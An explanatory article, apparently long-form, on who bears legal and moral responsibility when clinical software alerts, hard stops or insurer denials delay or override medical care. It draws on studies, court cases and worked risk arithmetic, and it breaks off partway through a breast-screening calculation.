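# Who Is Responsible When an AI System Delays or Overrides Medical Care: Malpractice, Consent and the Final Human Decision

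## How can software delay, block or overrule care?

Hospitals, clinics and insurance companies use software in treatment decisions. An advisory system gives a prediction, warning or recommendation and leaves the action to a clinician. An autonomous system takes or withholds a clinical action without a clinician deciding the individual case. Much medical software falls between the two, because a hospital can attach a rule to a prediction so that a score starts or stops a treatment. A patient who is harmed may try to hold several people and organisations responsible, and courts apply rules to them that were developed for careless people and faulty goods.

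In an invented case, a 44-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department at nine in the evening with fever, a stiff neck and confusion. The physician suspects bacterial meningitis, an infection around the brain that needs immediate treatment, and orders the antibiotic ceftriaxone. The hospital's medication-safety software finds "penicillin allergy" in her record (a rash at age six), scores the order as dangerous because the two drugs are related, and blocks it. Only the on-call pharmacist can release the order, but he is covering two hospitals and doesn't call back until one in the morning. Nobody gives her another antibiotic in the meantime. She survives but loses her hearing. Surgeons want to fit cochlear implants soon, because bone can grow into the inner ear after meningitis, but her insurer's software denies coverage.

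The physician could have tried another drug. The hospital bought the software, chose to have it block orders rather than just warn, and assigned one pharmacist to two sites. The developer built a score that gives a childhood rash the same weight as a life-threatening reaction. The insurer is holding up the implants. The U.S. regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides which medical software needs its review before sale and may never have reviewed this program.

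### Five ways software affects timing and choice

| What the software does | Who can reverse it | How long that takes | If nobody responds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shows a warning that the clinician can dismiss | The clinician who sees it | Seconds | The clinician's plan stands |
| Triggers a mandatory protocol | Usually a physician | Minutes, if one is nearby | The protocol runs |
| Imposes a hard stop, which holds an order until someone takes an extra step outside the normal workflow | A pharmacist or specialist, or the prescriber by changing the order | A phone call, or hours at night | The patient goes without |
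| Refuses payment | The insurer, on appeal | Days to weeks | The patient pays or goes without |
| Decides autonomously | Whoever notices | Seconds at a bedside, otherwise days or longer | The machine's decision stands |

Clinicians quickly dismiss most warnings. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) analysed 66,049 reminders about urinary catheters at a Singapore hospital campus. Physicians dismissed 91.2% of them, and they dismissed 72.5% of all the reminders in under three seconds. The average time physicians spent on a reminder fell from 5.9 seconds at the first exposure to 2.4 at the sixtieth. The 91.2% somewhat overstates the neglect, since a dismissed reminder came back whenever the physician reopened the chart, and each patient set off more than 30. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports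 that clinicians overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 drug-allergy warnings in its 2023 data. Such warnings hardly delay care, and they may not protect patients.

A protocol can turn the same sort of warning into an order. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that an AI system at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, flagged an elderly woman for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, which meant giving her intravenous fluids straight away. Adam Hart, an emergency nurse, saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, realised that her kidneys could not clear the fluid, and warned that it could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, and he refused. A physician who happened to overhear the argument reversed the order and prescribed dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding volume. (IBJ's *As AI nurses reshape hospital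 care, human nurses are pushing back* reports that she got a slow infusion instead.) The system was officially advisory, and the hospital maintains that AI supports its staff's judgment and does not supersede it, but Hart was told to follow the alert despite his warning.

Removing the human step can also save time that patients need. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study of an alert that calls a hospital's rapid response team without a nurse or physician deciding whether to call. The team went out more often and fewer inpatients died, but this is an association, and other changes in care might explain some of it.

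A hard stop takes the decision away from the person who placed the order. The user can get past it only through significant action, such as calling a pharmacist or a medical specialist (Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes, 2018, *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*). The length of the delay depends on who answers and on what the designers decided should happen if no one does.

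Results from a Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital show how much these choices matter. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 123,914 prescriptions that the hospital's rule-based software flagged in 2024. A "reminder" flag only notified the physician, and 0.99% of those prescriptions were stopped. A "warning" flag required the physician to revise the prescription or write down a reason for keeping it, and 54.2% were stopped. A "mandatory" flag required the physician to change the prescription, whatever the reason for it, and 96.91% were stopped. The hospital presumably kept that level for the clearest errors, so the block does not explain the whole gap. When a pharmacist was online, a warning-level prescription with a written reason went to the pharmacist, who had 30 seconds to respond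 before it went through automatically. If the pharmacist refused it, the physician could still insist by writing another reason. In the meningitis case, silence has the opposite effect, and the drug is withheld. The review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites a near-hard stop that did cause clinically important delays to treatment.

When an insurer refuses coverage, the clinician's order still stands, but the insurer won't pay for the treatment. The refusal usually comes through prior authorization, the requirement that an insurer approve a treatment before it will pay. The physician can contest the refusal, but only the insurer or a reviewer above it can reverse it. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage (private plans that cover older and disabled Americans) generally allow a plan 72 hours to decide an urgent appeal and 30 days to decide an ordinary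 one about care the patient has not yet received. JUCM's *AMA Doubles Down on Limits For Artificial Intelligence* reports that the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest physicians' organisation, opposes letting autonomous or semi-autonomous systems replace physician review in these decisions.

Software still rarely makes treatment decisions on its own. In Utah, a chatbot renews prescriptions in a pilot that physician associations oppose, and Scientific American also describes systems that can adjust a patient's oxygen or reorder an emergency-room queue with little human input. A nurse at the bedside can take over the oxygen control in seconds, but a patient who has been moved down the queue doesn't know it, and perhaps nobody else does until she gets worse.

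### How common these systems are

The AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) collected responses from 1,692 US physicians in January and early February. Of these, 81% reported awareness or use of AI in their practice, a figure news reports often give as the share who use it. The survey found that 72% had built at least one AI tool into their work, up from 38% in 2023. Most of this use was for reading and paperwork, with 39% using AI to summarise research and standards of care, compared with 17% using it to assist diagnosis. Physicians ranked clear liability rules first among the regulatory steps that would most increase their trust in AI and their willingness to adopt it.

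Summaries can also shape treatment. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinical questions, grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and that 51.9% of queries concerned clinical decisions. Use is more moderate outside the United States. Business Standard's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance* describes a survey by the publisher Elsevier of 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries, which found that 49% used AI at work.

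These surveys mostly count tools that clinicians choose to use, whereas the hospital installs hard stops. Better evidence on hospital-installed software comes from ASTP (2025), the US health department's technology-policy office, which found that 71% of American hospitals had predictive AI built into their electronic records in 2024. That figure does not show how many of those predictions can trigger or block anything.

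### Harm from acting and harm from waiting

Software can trigger the wrong treatment or block the right one. If Hart had given the fluids and the woman's lungs had filled, staff would probably have noticed within hours, while the bag of fluid was still hanging by the bed. The harm is harder to spot in the chart of the woman with meningitis, which shows a dangerous infection followed by a known complication. A safety system stopped an order at nine o'clock because it had scored the order as unsafe, and few people would think to file an incident report about that.

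Hospital statistics can also hide the harm. Tang and colleagues define a successful interception as a flagged prescription that did not go out. That measure is sensible in a clinic where the most common flag concerned the dose of a nasal spray. In the emergency department, it would count the four-hour block on ceftriaxone as a success.

An alert about one patient can delay care for another. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that he estimated roughly half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false positives. He said staff had to evaluate each one, which pulled nurses away from patients they already knew to be at high risk. Kaiser says the tools support clinicians and that decisions remain with care teams. If a patient deteriorates while a nurse is checking an alert about someone else, the patient's record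 will not mention that alert.

Then there is proof. A block at least leaves timestamps, which is more than a hesitant physician leaves, so the length of the delay is easy to establish. Its effect is not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 in 100 such patients lose their hearing when they get the antibiotic promptly and 16 in 100 when they get it four hours late. Of the 16, the delay accounts for 6. On the simplest reckoning, then, the chance that the delay cost this woman her hearing is 6/16, or 37.5%, and an American civil court ordinarily requires more than 50%. The delay would have to more than double the risk before she could win on the figures alone. Among a thousand patients like her the block would deafen sixty, and not one of the sixty could prove it from the statistics. (Some states soften this through loss of a chance, a doctrine that compensates a patient for the reduced probability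 of recovery itself.)

Causation tends to be easier to show by the same calculation when a patient receives the wrong treatment. A dialysis patient has little risk of severe fluid overload without a large infusion, so when overload follows one, the infusion accounts for nearly all of the probability.

### Negligence, vicarious liability and product liability

Malpractice is negligence by a health professional. The injured patient has to prove four elements: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, harm, and that the breach caused the harm.

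- **Duty.** The physician owed the woman care from the moment she took her on as a patient. This is seldom in dispute.
- **Breach.** The physician fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent clinician of the same specialty would have done in the circumstances. Expert witnesses would argue over whether such a physician, facing a blocked screen and a silent phone, would have switched antibiotics by half past nine.
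- **Causation.** The breach, and not the meningitis alone, led to the deafness. Here the woman meets the arithmetic above.
- **Damage.** She suffered an actual injury. Had she recovered completely she would have no claim worth bringing, however bad the four hours were.

Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for its employees' negligence at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Nurses are mostly hospital employees. Many American physicians are independent contractors, but a hospital may still be liable for a physician's negligence if it presented the physician as its own and the patient relied on that. Either way, someone must have been negligent. If the physician and the pharmacist both acted reasonably, the hospital is not vicariously liable, and the woman would have to show that the hospital itself was careless, for instance in how it set up the software or staffed the night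 shift.

Product liability applies to the maker or seller of a defective product, and the patient often does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The defect can be in the design (a score that cannot distinguish a rash from a collapse), in the instructions and warnings (no notice that old allergy entries are unreliable), or in a single copy that departs from the design, which is more common with hip implants than with software. American courts have mostly hesitated to apply these rules to clinical software because, they reason, it only advises and a physician decides. That reasoning fits a warning the physician can dismiss reasonably well, but it fits a hard stop poorly, because the physician did decide and the software prevented her from carrying out the decision.

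### Four senses of accountability

One kind of responsibility is legal liability, which the three doctrines above cover. It means that a court can make someone pay. Professional discipline is separate. A licensing board can restrict or revoke a clinician's licence without a lawsuit, and in some cases without an injured patient, but it has no power over software engineers, who need no licence to practise. Moral blame depends on what a person knew and could control. When a machine causes harm and no person meets those conditions, philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Responsibility can also mean a duty to tell the patient what happened and why, whether or not anyone did wrong.

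One person can have some of these responsibilities and not others. If the pharmacist spent those four hours on a cardiac arrest at the other hospital, few would blame him and no board would pursue him, but the woman is still entitled to hear why no one called. Hart risked discipline for refusing an instruction, but he might have been sued if he had obeyed it. Three-quarters of hospitals told ASTP that several entities were accountable for evaluating their predictive AI, but this covers only who has the job of checking it, not who pays for a failure or who talks to the family.

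That conversation is hard when the software gives no reasons. Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health in California, told Scientific American that she worked with a chest sensor that flagged changes in a patient's vital signs without specifics. A nurse who had left one patient to answer such an alert for another could tell the first patient's family little more than that the device had gone off.

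## Do automatic stops and alerts protect patients or harm them?

Clinicians dismiss most warnings within seconds, so hospitals sometimes block the order instead. Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues tested such a block in a randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals, published in 2010. The block changed prescribing far more than the usual phone call from a pharmacist did, but the university's ethics board ended the trial early because some patients were getting drugs they needed late or not at all.

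### The Philadelphia trial

The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (Bactrim), an antibiotic that makes a patient on warfarin much more likely to bleed. In an announcement from Penn Medicine, Strom called this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter". If a hard stop is worth having for any pair of drugs, it should be worth having for these.

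The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians, about 95% of them resident physicians, to two groups. For the control group, the hospitals kept their existing practice, in which a pharmacist phoned anyone who ordered the two drugs together. For the other group, the ordering software blocked the second drug. If that drug was the antibiotic, a message said the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed it, in which case the prescriber could phone the pharmacy (Strom and Schinnar, 2011, *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*). The order also went through if the prescriber typed in that the antibiotic was meant to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that attacks people with weak immune systems, but clinicians did this for only seven alerts. The researchers called the block a "nearly" hard stop because of these exceptions.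 If the second drug was warfarin, the message offered no urgent-need exception and said the order would go through once the prescriber canceled the antibiotic.

The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians in the hard-stop group responded this way to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%). In the control group, where the software logged the same conflicts without displaying an alert, they did so in 20 of 148 cases (13.5%). The gap was widest in the first three months, then narrowed but did not close. HealthExec's *CPOE hard-stop alerts have limitations* reports that when clinicians in the hard-stop group reordered within ten minutes, the drug was warfarin in 78 of 83 cases.

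The ethics board had at first doubted that it could approve the trial at all, because it thought the block was so sure to work that withholding it from the control group would be wrong. It agreed on condition that the researchers check every month for unintended harm. Those checks found four patients in the hard-stop group:

- One received the antibiotic three days late.
- One, who was critically ill, did not get the antibiotic needed to prevent an infection.
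- One received warfarin a day late.
- One received warfarin three days late.

The board stopped the trial in February 2007, after six of the planned seven months. The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, and Penn Medicine states that none of the four was harmed. But Strom told HealthExec that the intervention "caused harm", which is true only if going without a necessary drug counts as harm in itself.

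The orders that set off the alert in the hard-stop group involved 52 patients, so about one in thirteen had treatment delayed or omitted. The main results probably counted those delays as successes, because an alert was considered successful if the drug was not reordered within ten minutes, even if the patient received it three days later. Nobody counted the bleeds that the block prevented, so the board acted on a known risk without a figure for the benefit. Strom and Schinnar write that it is unclear whether the benefit outweighed the harm, and that finding out would have required reviewing the records of the patients who did receive both drugs.

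This software applied a fixed rule to two drug names and used no AI. A model that learned from patient records might block fewer people who need both drugs, but those it wrongly blocked would wait just as long for a pharmacist. After the trial, the hospitals kept the pharmacist's phone call. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, and some of them, such as patients with HIV, had good reasons to.

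### How often clinicians override alerts, and why

Warnings that clinicians can dismiss avoid these delays, but clinicians often dismiss them. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug-interaction alerts and found an average override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Whether this is a problem depends on how many of the overrides were mistakes, and estimates of that share range from 3.2% to more than 90%. Either the alerts varied greatly in quality or the people judging the overrides used very different standards.

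The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue, meaning that clinicians stop responding properly because so many alerts are excessive or irrelevant. This is plausible, but Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only one of 22 systematic reviews defined how to measure it. A clinician who dismisses nine alerts out of ten may be paying full attention if those nine were bad. Ray and colleagues propose looking instead for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. The fading effect in Philadelphia looks something like that, except that the researchers there tracked "desired" responses, some of which were bad for the patient.

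*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large academic health system where pop-ups that demand a response appeared 53,106 times a month on inpatient wards and took up about 71 hours of clinicians' time. They took under five seconds each on average, so they probably disrupt work more by breaking clinicians' concentration than by using up their time.

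Doctors often have good reasons for overriding alerts. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied an alert for primary care patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. It appeared as soon as the doctor opened the chart and would not close until the doctor accepted it, deferred it or gave a reason for overriding it. (The paper calls this a hard stop, though doctors could get past it by picking a reason from a list.) Doctors overrode 59.6% of the 1,243 alerts and deferred another 14.6%. One typed "PLEASE ELIMINATE A BPA THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT", BPA being the vendor's term for such an alert. Others noted that the patient had reacted badly to the recommended drug before, or that a second blood pressure reading was normal.

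A blood pressure alert came with its recommended orders already selected, and in four cases doctors seem to have signed one by mistake. One patient wrote to ask why the medication list included losartan, a blood pressure drug the patient had never taken. Even so, blood pressure fell more in patients whose doctors saw the alert than in patients whose doctors did not, apparently because doctors who closed the alert ordered similar treatment separately. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that clinicians ignored the advice.

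Most studies of alerts measure prescribing but not what happens to patients. In *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, 58 of 69 studies found better prescribing, but only about ten measured patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit. Prescribing improved in 8 of the 13 randomised trials (62%), compared with 89% of the before-and-after studies and time series, which are weaker designs.

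Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, used stricter criteria and included eight studies covering 43,413 patients. The alerts changed prescribing modestly. Their effect on the odds of the drug interactions they were meant to prevent could have been anything from a 44% fall to a 34% rise, and death rates did not differ reliably either.

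Hard stops, which block staff from proceeding, seem to achieve more than alerts that only warn them. TechTarget describes a review of hard-stop studies in which 11 of 15 found improvements in how staff delivered care. Half of the studies that looked at patients' health also found improvements, including fewer blood clots in trauma patients and fewer allergic reactions to drugs. Hard stops did better in three of the four studies that compared them directly with softer alerts. But 11 studies in the review also reported unintended consequences, including delayed care and staff finding ways around the blocked screen.

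### Two nurses and the sepsis alert

Alerts can also prompt treatment. Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse who refused to give a dialysis patient intravenous fluids, told Scientific American that the sepsis alert appeared while he was still listening to the ambulance crew's report. The charge nurse gave instructions, including the fluids, before he had examined the patient. The hospital declined to discuss the case, so this account comes only from Hart, as does the belief that the fluids could have led to a life-threatening complication. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) lists the alert's developer as unknown, so the system's accuracy can't be looked up. The alert may have correctly detected an infection, but Hart objected to the standard treatment that the hospital had attached to it.

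Melissa Beebe, the California nurse who found the chest sensor's alerts vague, had earlier disagreed with an alert that one of her patients at UC Davis Medical Center had sepsis. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* summarises what she told the Wall Street Journal. She was sure that the alert was wrong and that the algorithm had not allowed for the patient's leukaemia. She said hospital rules required her to follow the protocol unless a physician approved an override, and that she could be disciplined if she overrode the alert and was wrong. So she drew his blood, although this could expose him to infection and add to his costs, and the test came back negative.

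UC Davis disputes her account of the rules. It told the Journal that the protocol was recommended, not required, and that nurses are not disciplined for overriding an algorithm unless they do something "blatantly against standards of care". It said a nurse who disagrees should use clinical judgment and contact the physician. In both versions the nurse ends up phoning a doctor, but they differ on what would have happened to Beebe if she had declined to follow the protocol. The negative test does not show that the alert was unreasonable. Leukaemia and its treatment weaken the immune system, sepsis can kill such a patient quickly, and a blood draw is a far smaller imposition than a large infusion into someone whose kidneys have failed.

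National Nurses United, a nurses' union, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, and 24% said that AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interests. Of these, 17% said they could override the system, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor. The union has taken a side in this dispute, and the survey measured only what nurses believed. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at a Michigan hospital, told the Journal that newer nurses often had the reverse problem of trusting the algorithm over their own observations. This is a case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

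### Sepsis alerts can speed treatment

However, there is decent evidence that sepsis alerts get antibiotics to patients sooner. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed AI tools that clinicians had used on live patients. In one randomised trial with 598 emergency patients, an AI flag went to the treating staff and an automatic notice went to a pharmacist. The pharmacist's job was to speed up treatment, unlike in the meningitis case, where the drug was held until a pharmacist called back. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in the comparison group. They also spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5.

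*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a Thai trial that found a similar effect. With the alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% without it.

It is harder to establish whether alerts reduce deaths. The largest randomised trial is SCREEN, published by Yaseen Arabi and colleagues in 2025 and appraised by Critical Care Reviews. The researchers switched on a sepsis alert ward by ward at five Saudi hospitals and followed 60,055 patients. The alert again used a simple rule, firing when a patient had two of three signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state). In the raw figures, 3.2% of patients died with the alert on and 3.1% with it off. After the researchers adjusted for calendar time and differences between wards, the alert was associated with a 15%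 lower risk of death.

Adjustment was reasonable because the alert came on in the middle of the pandemic, and 11.8% of the patients admitted with it on had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% of the others. Still, the whole benefit depends on getting that adjustment right. The trial also found possible harms. Among patients who triggered the alert, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when staff could see it, compared with 6.8% when it ran silently. Across all patients, the adjusted odds of starting dialysis were 20% higher with the alert on, and the odds of a new *C. difficile* infection, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotics, were 30% higher.

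The largest reductions in deaths come from non-randomised studies. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) examined a sepsis model from Epic, the biggest American vendor of electronic records, in one health system. While clinicians could see the model's output, 1.21% of inpatients died, compared with the 1.82% the researchers expected without it, and fewer patients than expected received antibiotics. A one-third reduction in deaths among all inpatients is a large effect to attribute to one sepsis warning. The period with the model also ran only from late August to late December, so it excluded the second half of winter.

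The timing of a prediction also matters. Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reported on a study of an Epic model that seemed to reflect what doctors already suspected. When the researchers used only data from before a blood culture was ordered, the model gave higher risk scores to 53% of the patients who went on to develop sepsis, which is close to chance. Epic says its second version performs better.

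In 2026, the FDA cleared a rival system from Johns Hopkins University and Bayesian Health. The company says it is the first AI device cleared to detect sepsis before clinicians suspect it. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* cites a 2022 study in which patients were 18% less likely to die when clinicians acted on the system's alerts. The study compared alerts that clinicians confirmed with those they didn't. Clinicians may confirm an alert sooner when the case is clear or the ward is quiet, and patients might do better in those conditions even without the software.

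### The override that killed Charlene Murphey

An override can also be fatal. In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, went to an electronic drug cabinet to fetch the sedative Versed for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who was anxious about a scan. Vaught typed "VE", but the cabinet listed Versed under its generic name, midazolam, so the search did not find it. She then used the override function, which gave her access to more drugs, and took out vecuronium by mistake. Murphey died after receiving vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those needed to breathe.

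After the override, Vaught missed several signs that she had the wrong drug. Vecuronium comes as a powder that a nurse has to mix with liquid, whereas Versed is already liquid. Its vial cap also carried a warning about a paralysing agent. In March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and a judge later sentenced her to three years' probation. Tennessee's nursing board had already revoked her licence.

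She admitted the mistake, but said that nurses at Vanderbilt were overriding the cabinets every day because problems with a new records system were delaying access to drugs. If she is right, the hospital had made the cabinets so hard to use normally that overrides had become routine and no longer alerted anyone to danger. The cabinet ran conventional software, as did the block in Philadelphia. A lock that opened only when a pharmacist or second nurse confirmed the drug would very probably have saved Murphey. Requiring a third letter in the drug search might also have saved her, since that is enough to distinguish Versed from vecuronium.

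### When does a stop do net harm?

The Philadelphia patients needed a block that could be overridden, but such a block would not have protected Murphey. To compare the risk of blocking a needed drug with the risk of allowing a harmful one, suppose that software blocks 100 orders, of which 95 are unwise and 5 are for drugs the patients need. Only 2% of the unwise orders would have caused serious harm, because most patients would have tolerated the drug or someone would have caught the error. Delay would seriously harm half of the patients who need the drug. On average, the block would prevent 1.9 serious harms and cause 2.5.

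- Harms prevented: 95 × 0.02 = 1.9
- Harms caused: 5 × 0.50 = 2.5

The software is right 95% of the time and still leaves patients slightly worse off.

If clinicians can override the stop but do so with rather poor judgment, they might let through 4 of the 5 needed orders but also 20 of the 95 unwise ones. The stop would still block 75 unwise orders, which prevents 1.5 serious harms, and delay one needed order, which causes 0.5. The net effect would now be one serious harm prevented for every 100 blocks.

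The high rates of inappropriate override in some of the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed are a poor argument for preventing clinicians from overriding the system, unless somebody also counts what the appropriate overrides achieved. An auditor who saw only that 20 of the hospital's 24 overrides were inappropriate might well recommend abolishing the override, which would take the hospital from preventing one harm to causing 0.6.

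| Design, per 100 flagged orders | Harms prevented | Harms caused | Balance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning that everyone dismisses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard stop, slow release | 1.9 | 2.5 | 0.6 caused |
| Stop that clinicians can override | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 prevented |
| Hard stop, fast release | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 prevented |

The last row assumes a pharmacist answers the phone within minutes, so only 10% of the delays to needed drugs cause serious harm. With these numbers, staffing the phone does more good than letting clinicians override the stop. The second row applies to a hospital that can't staff the phone at night.

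To generalize the example, let *p* be the share of blocked orders that patients needed, *u* the chance that an unwise order causes serious harm, and *d* the chance that delaying a needed order does. A stop with no override does net harm when *p* × *d* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *u*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *u* / (*u* + *d*). In the example, that threshold is 0.02 / 0.52, which is just under 4%, or about one blocked order in 26.

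Vecuronium is almost certain to cause serious harm if given by mistake to a patient who is breathing unaided, so *u* is nearly 1. If *d* is still one half, the threshold rises to about 67%, and a hard stop is worth having even when half the requests it blocks are legitimate. In an operating theatre, where almost every request for the drug is legitimate, the same stop would do net harm, so a single setting will not suit the whole hospital.

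Hospitals rarely know any of these three numbers. The Philadelphia researchers learned about their four patients only because the ethics board had insisted on monthly checks.

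## When is a clinician negligent for obeying or overriding the machine?

Hospitals rarely know how often their alerts are wrong, and the clinician who has to decide whether to follow one knows even less. A court will review her decision only if the patient is harmed. The standard of care doesn't specify how much weight she should give the software's advice. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that lawyers have few precedents, so they have to argue from older cases and from experiments in which members of the public act as jurors. The older cases and the experiments support different conclusions.

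### Eight ways it can turn out

In 2019, the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen used a hypothetical patient to work out the traditional answer. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) retells the example. A woman has ovarian cancer, and her hospital routinely uses an AI tool to recommend a dose of chemotherapy. The cases differ in whether the tool recommends the standard dose or an unusual one, whether its recommendation is right for her, and whether her physician follows it. If there are only two doses to choose from, rejecting one means giving the other.

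| AI recommends | Right for this patient? | Physician | What happens | Physician exposed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard dose | Yes | Follows | Patient does well | No |
| Standard dose | Yes | Rejects | Unusual dose harms her | Yes |
| Standard dose | No | Follows | Standard dose harms her | No |
| Standard dose | No | Rejects | Patient does well | No |
| Unusual dose | Yes | Follows | Patient does well | No |
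| Unusual dose | Yes | Rejects | Standard dose harms her | No |
| Unusual dose | No | Follows | Unusual dose harms her | Yes |
| Unusual dose | No | Rejects | Patient does well | No |

Four of the eight patients do well and have no grounds to sue. The other four are harmed, and in those cases the physician risks liability only if she gave the unusual dose, whether she was following the AI or overriding it. A physician who worried only about lawsuits would therefore use the tool to confirm what she already meant to do and otherwise ignore it. Some patients would then miss out on unusual treatment that would have worked.

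A physician who is exposed to liability won't necessarily be found liable. American courts commonly protect a physician who does what a respectable minority of the profession does, even if most of her colleagues would have done something else. That rule also suggests how the table will change. Courts will probably excuse physicians for trusting AI well before they punish them for distrusting it. Once a respectable minority of oncologists follows AI dosing, a physician who accepts bad advice to give an unusual dose can cite their practice in her defense. A physician who rejects good advice and gives the standard dose will be protected for longer, because the old practice will remain respectable for years after a better one appears.

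The table rests on the assumption that everyone knows what standard care is. When the sepsis alert fired for Adam Hart's dialysis patient in Nevada, the charge nurse treated the hospital's protocol as the standard and Hart's refusal as a departure from it. But the standard of care depends on the circumstances, and this patient's kidneys couldn't clear the fluid. On Hart's account, refusing to give it was standard care. A protocol or an AI recommendation is evidence of what competent clinicians do, but a court can still find that they would have treated this patient differently.

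### When the software recommends waiting

The same reasoning works when the choice is between acting now and waiting. Suppose that the clinician waited and the patient suffered for it.

| | Competent clinicians would have acted | Competent clinicians would have waited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Software recommended acting** | Exposed, with a warning on record | Protected by the traditional rule |
| **Software recommended waiting** | Exposed, and the advice is a weak excuse | Protected |

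A man comes in with crushing chest pain, a triage tool rates him as low risk, and the physician puts off the ECG that any competent colleague would have ordered at once. The low score helps explain the delay, but it doesn't change what her colleagues would have done. By contrast, when a child has bumped her head but seems well, competent physicians often watch her for a few hours rather than scan her. If the software also recommends watching and the child turns out to have a bleed, the physician has a good defence, and would have had the same one without the software.

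A physician chooses a dose once, but she goes on choosing to wait for as long as she waits, and this difference matters a great deal in court. It may be reasonable to accept a low-risk score at nine o'clock but unreasonable to still rely on it at eleven, after the patient's blood pressure has dropped. In many cases the negligent act, if there is one, will be the failure to reassess the patient. A clinician who writes down when she will reassess, and what would change her mind, is in a much better position than one who writes "AI low risk".

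Often the software has produced no alert, rather than a recommendation to wait. The lack of an alert may only mean that the patient's score fell just below a threshold that the hospital raised to reduce nuisance alerts. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, considers a clinician who uses an AI tool meant to catch neurological tumours early. The tool fails to flag a brain tumour, the clinician investigates no further, and by the time anyone finds the tumour the damage is irreversible.

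Berz, a legal scholar at Oxford, thinks the clinician starts from a fairly safe position if a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England, has recommended the tool. The clinician loses that safety by using the tool outside its intended scope or on a kind of patient for whom nobody has validated it, or by failing to act on a history or laboratory results that pointed towards a tumour. The more serious the possible harm, the stronger the case for checking an unexplained AI result with an ordinary test.

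In the meningitis case, the software blocked the physician's order. She neither followed the software nor rejected it, so neither table covers her situation. Her liability depends on what she did over the next four hours.

### Must a doctor defer to a better machine?

Suppose that an AI tool finds more cancers than the average radiologist and raises fewer false alarms. A radiologist looks at a scan that the tool has flagged, disagrees, and turns out to be wrong. Berz argues that overruling a more accurate tool does not in itself make her negligent.

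Her argument is about English law. Under *Bolam*, a case from 1957, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what he did as proper. Under *Bolitho*, decided forty years later, that opinion must also have a logical basis, so a court can reject a common practice that makes no sense. Neither test refers to average accuracy. Berz argues that someone suing the radiologist has to show that the tool's superiority was decisive for the particular patient and doctor. A tool that outperforms the average radiologist may not outperform a good one. It may also do worse on groups of patients who were scarce in its training data, and a rule of general deference would accept worse care for those patients in exchange for better average results.

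Berz also gives some figures for breast screening that help her case more than she makes them. About 1% of the women screened have cancer, the test catches 90% of the cancers, and it wrongly flags 9% of the healthy women. For a thousand women this means:

- Cancers flagged: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- Healthy women flagged: 990 × 0.09 = 89
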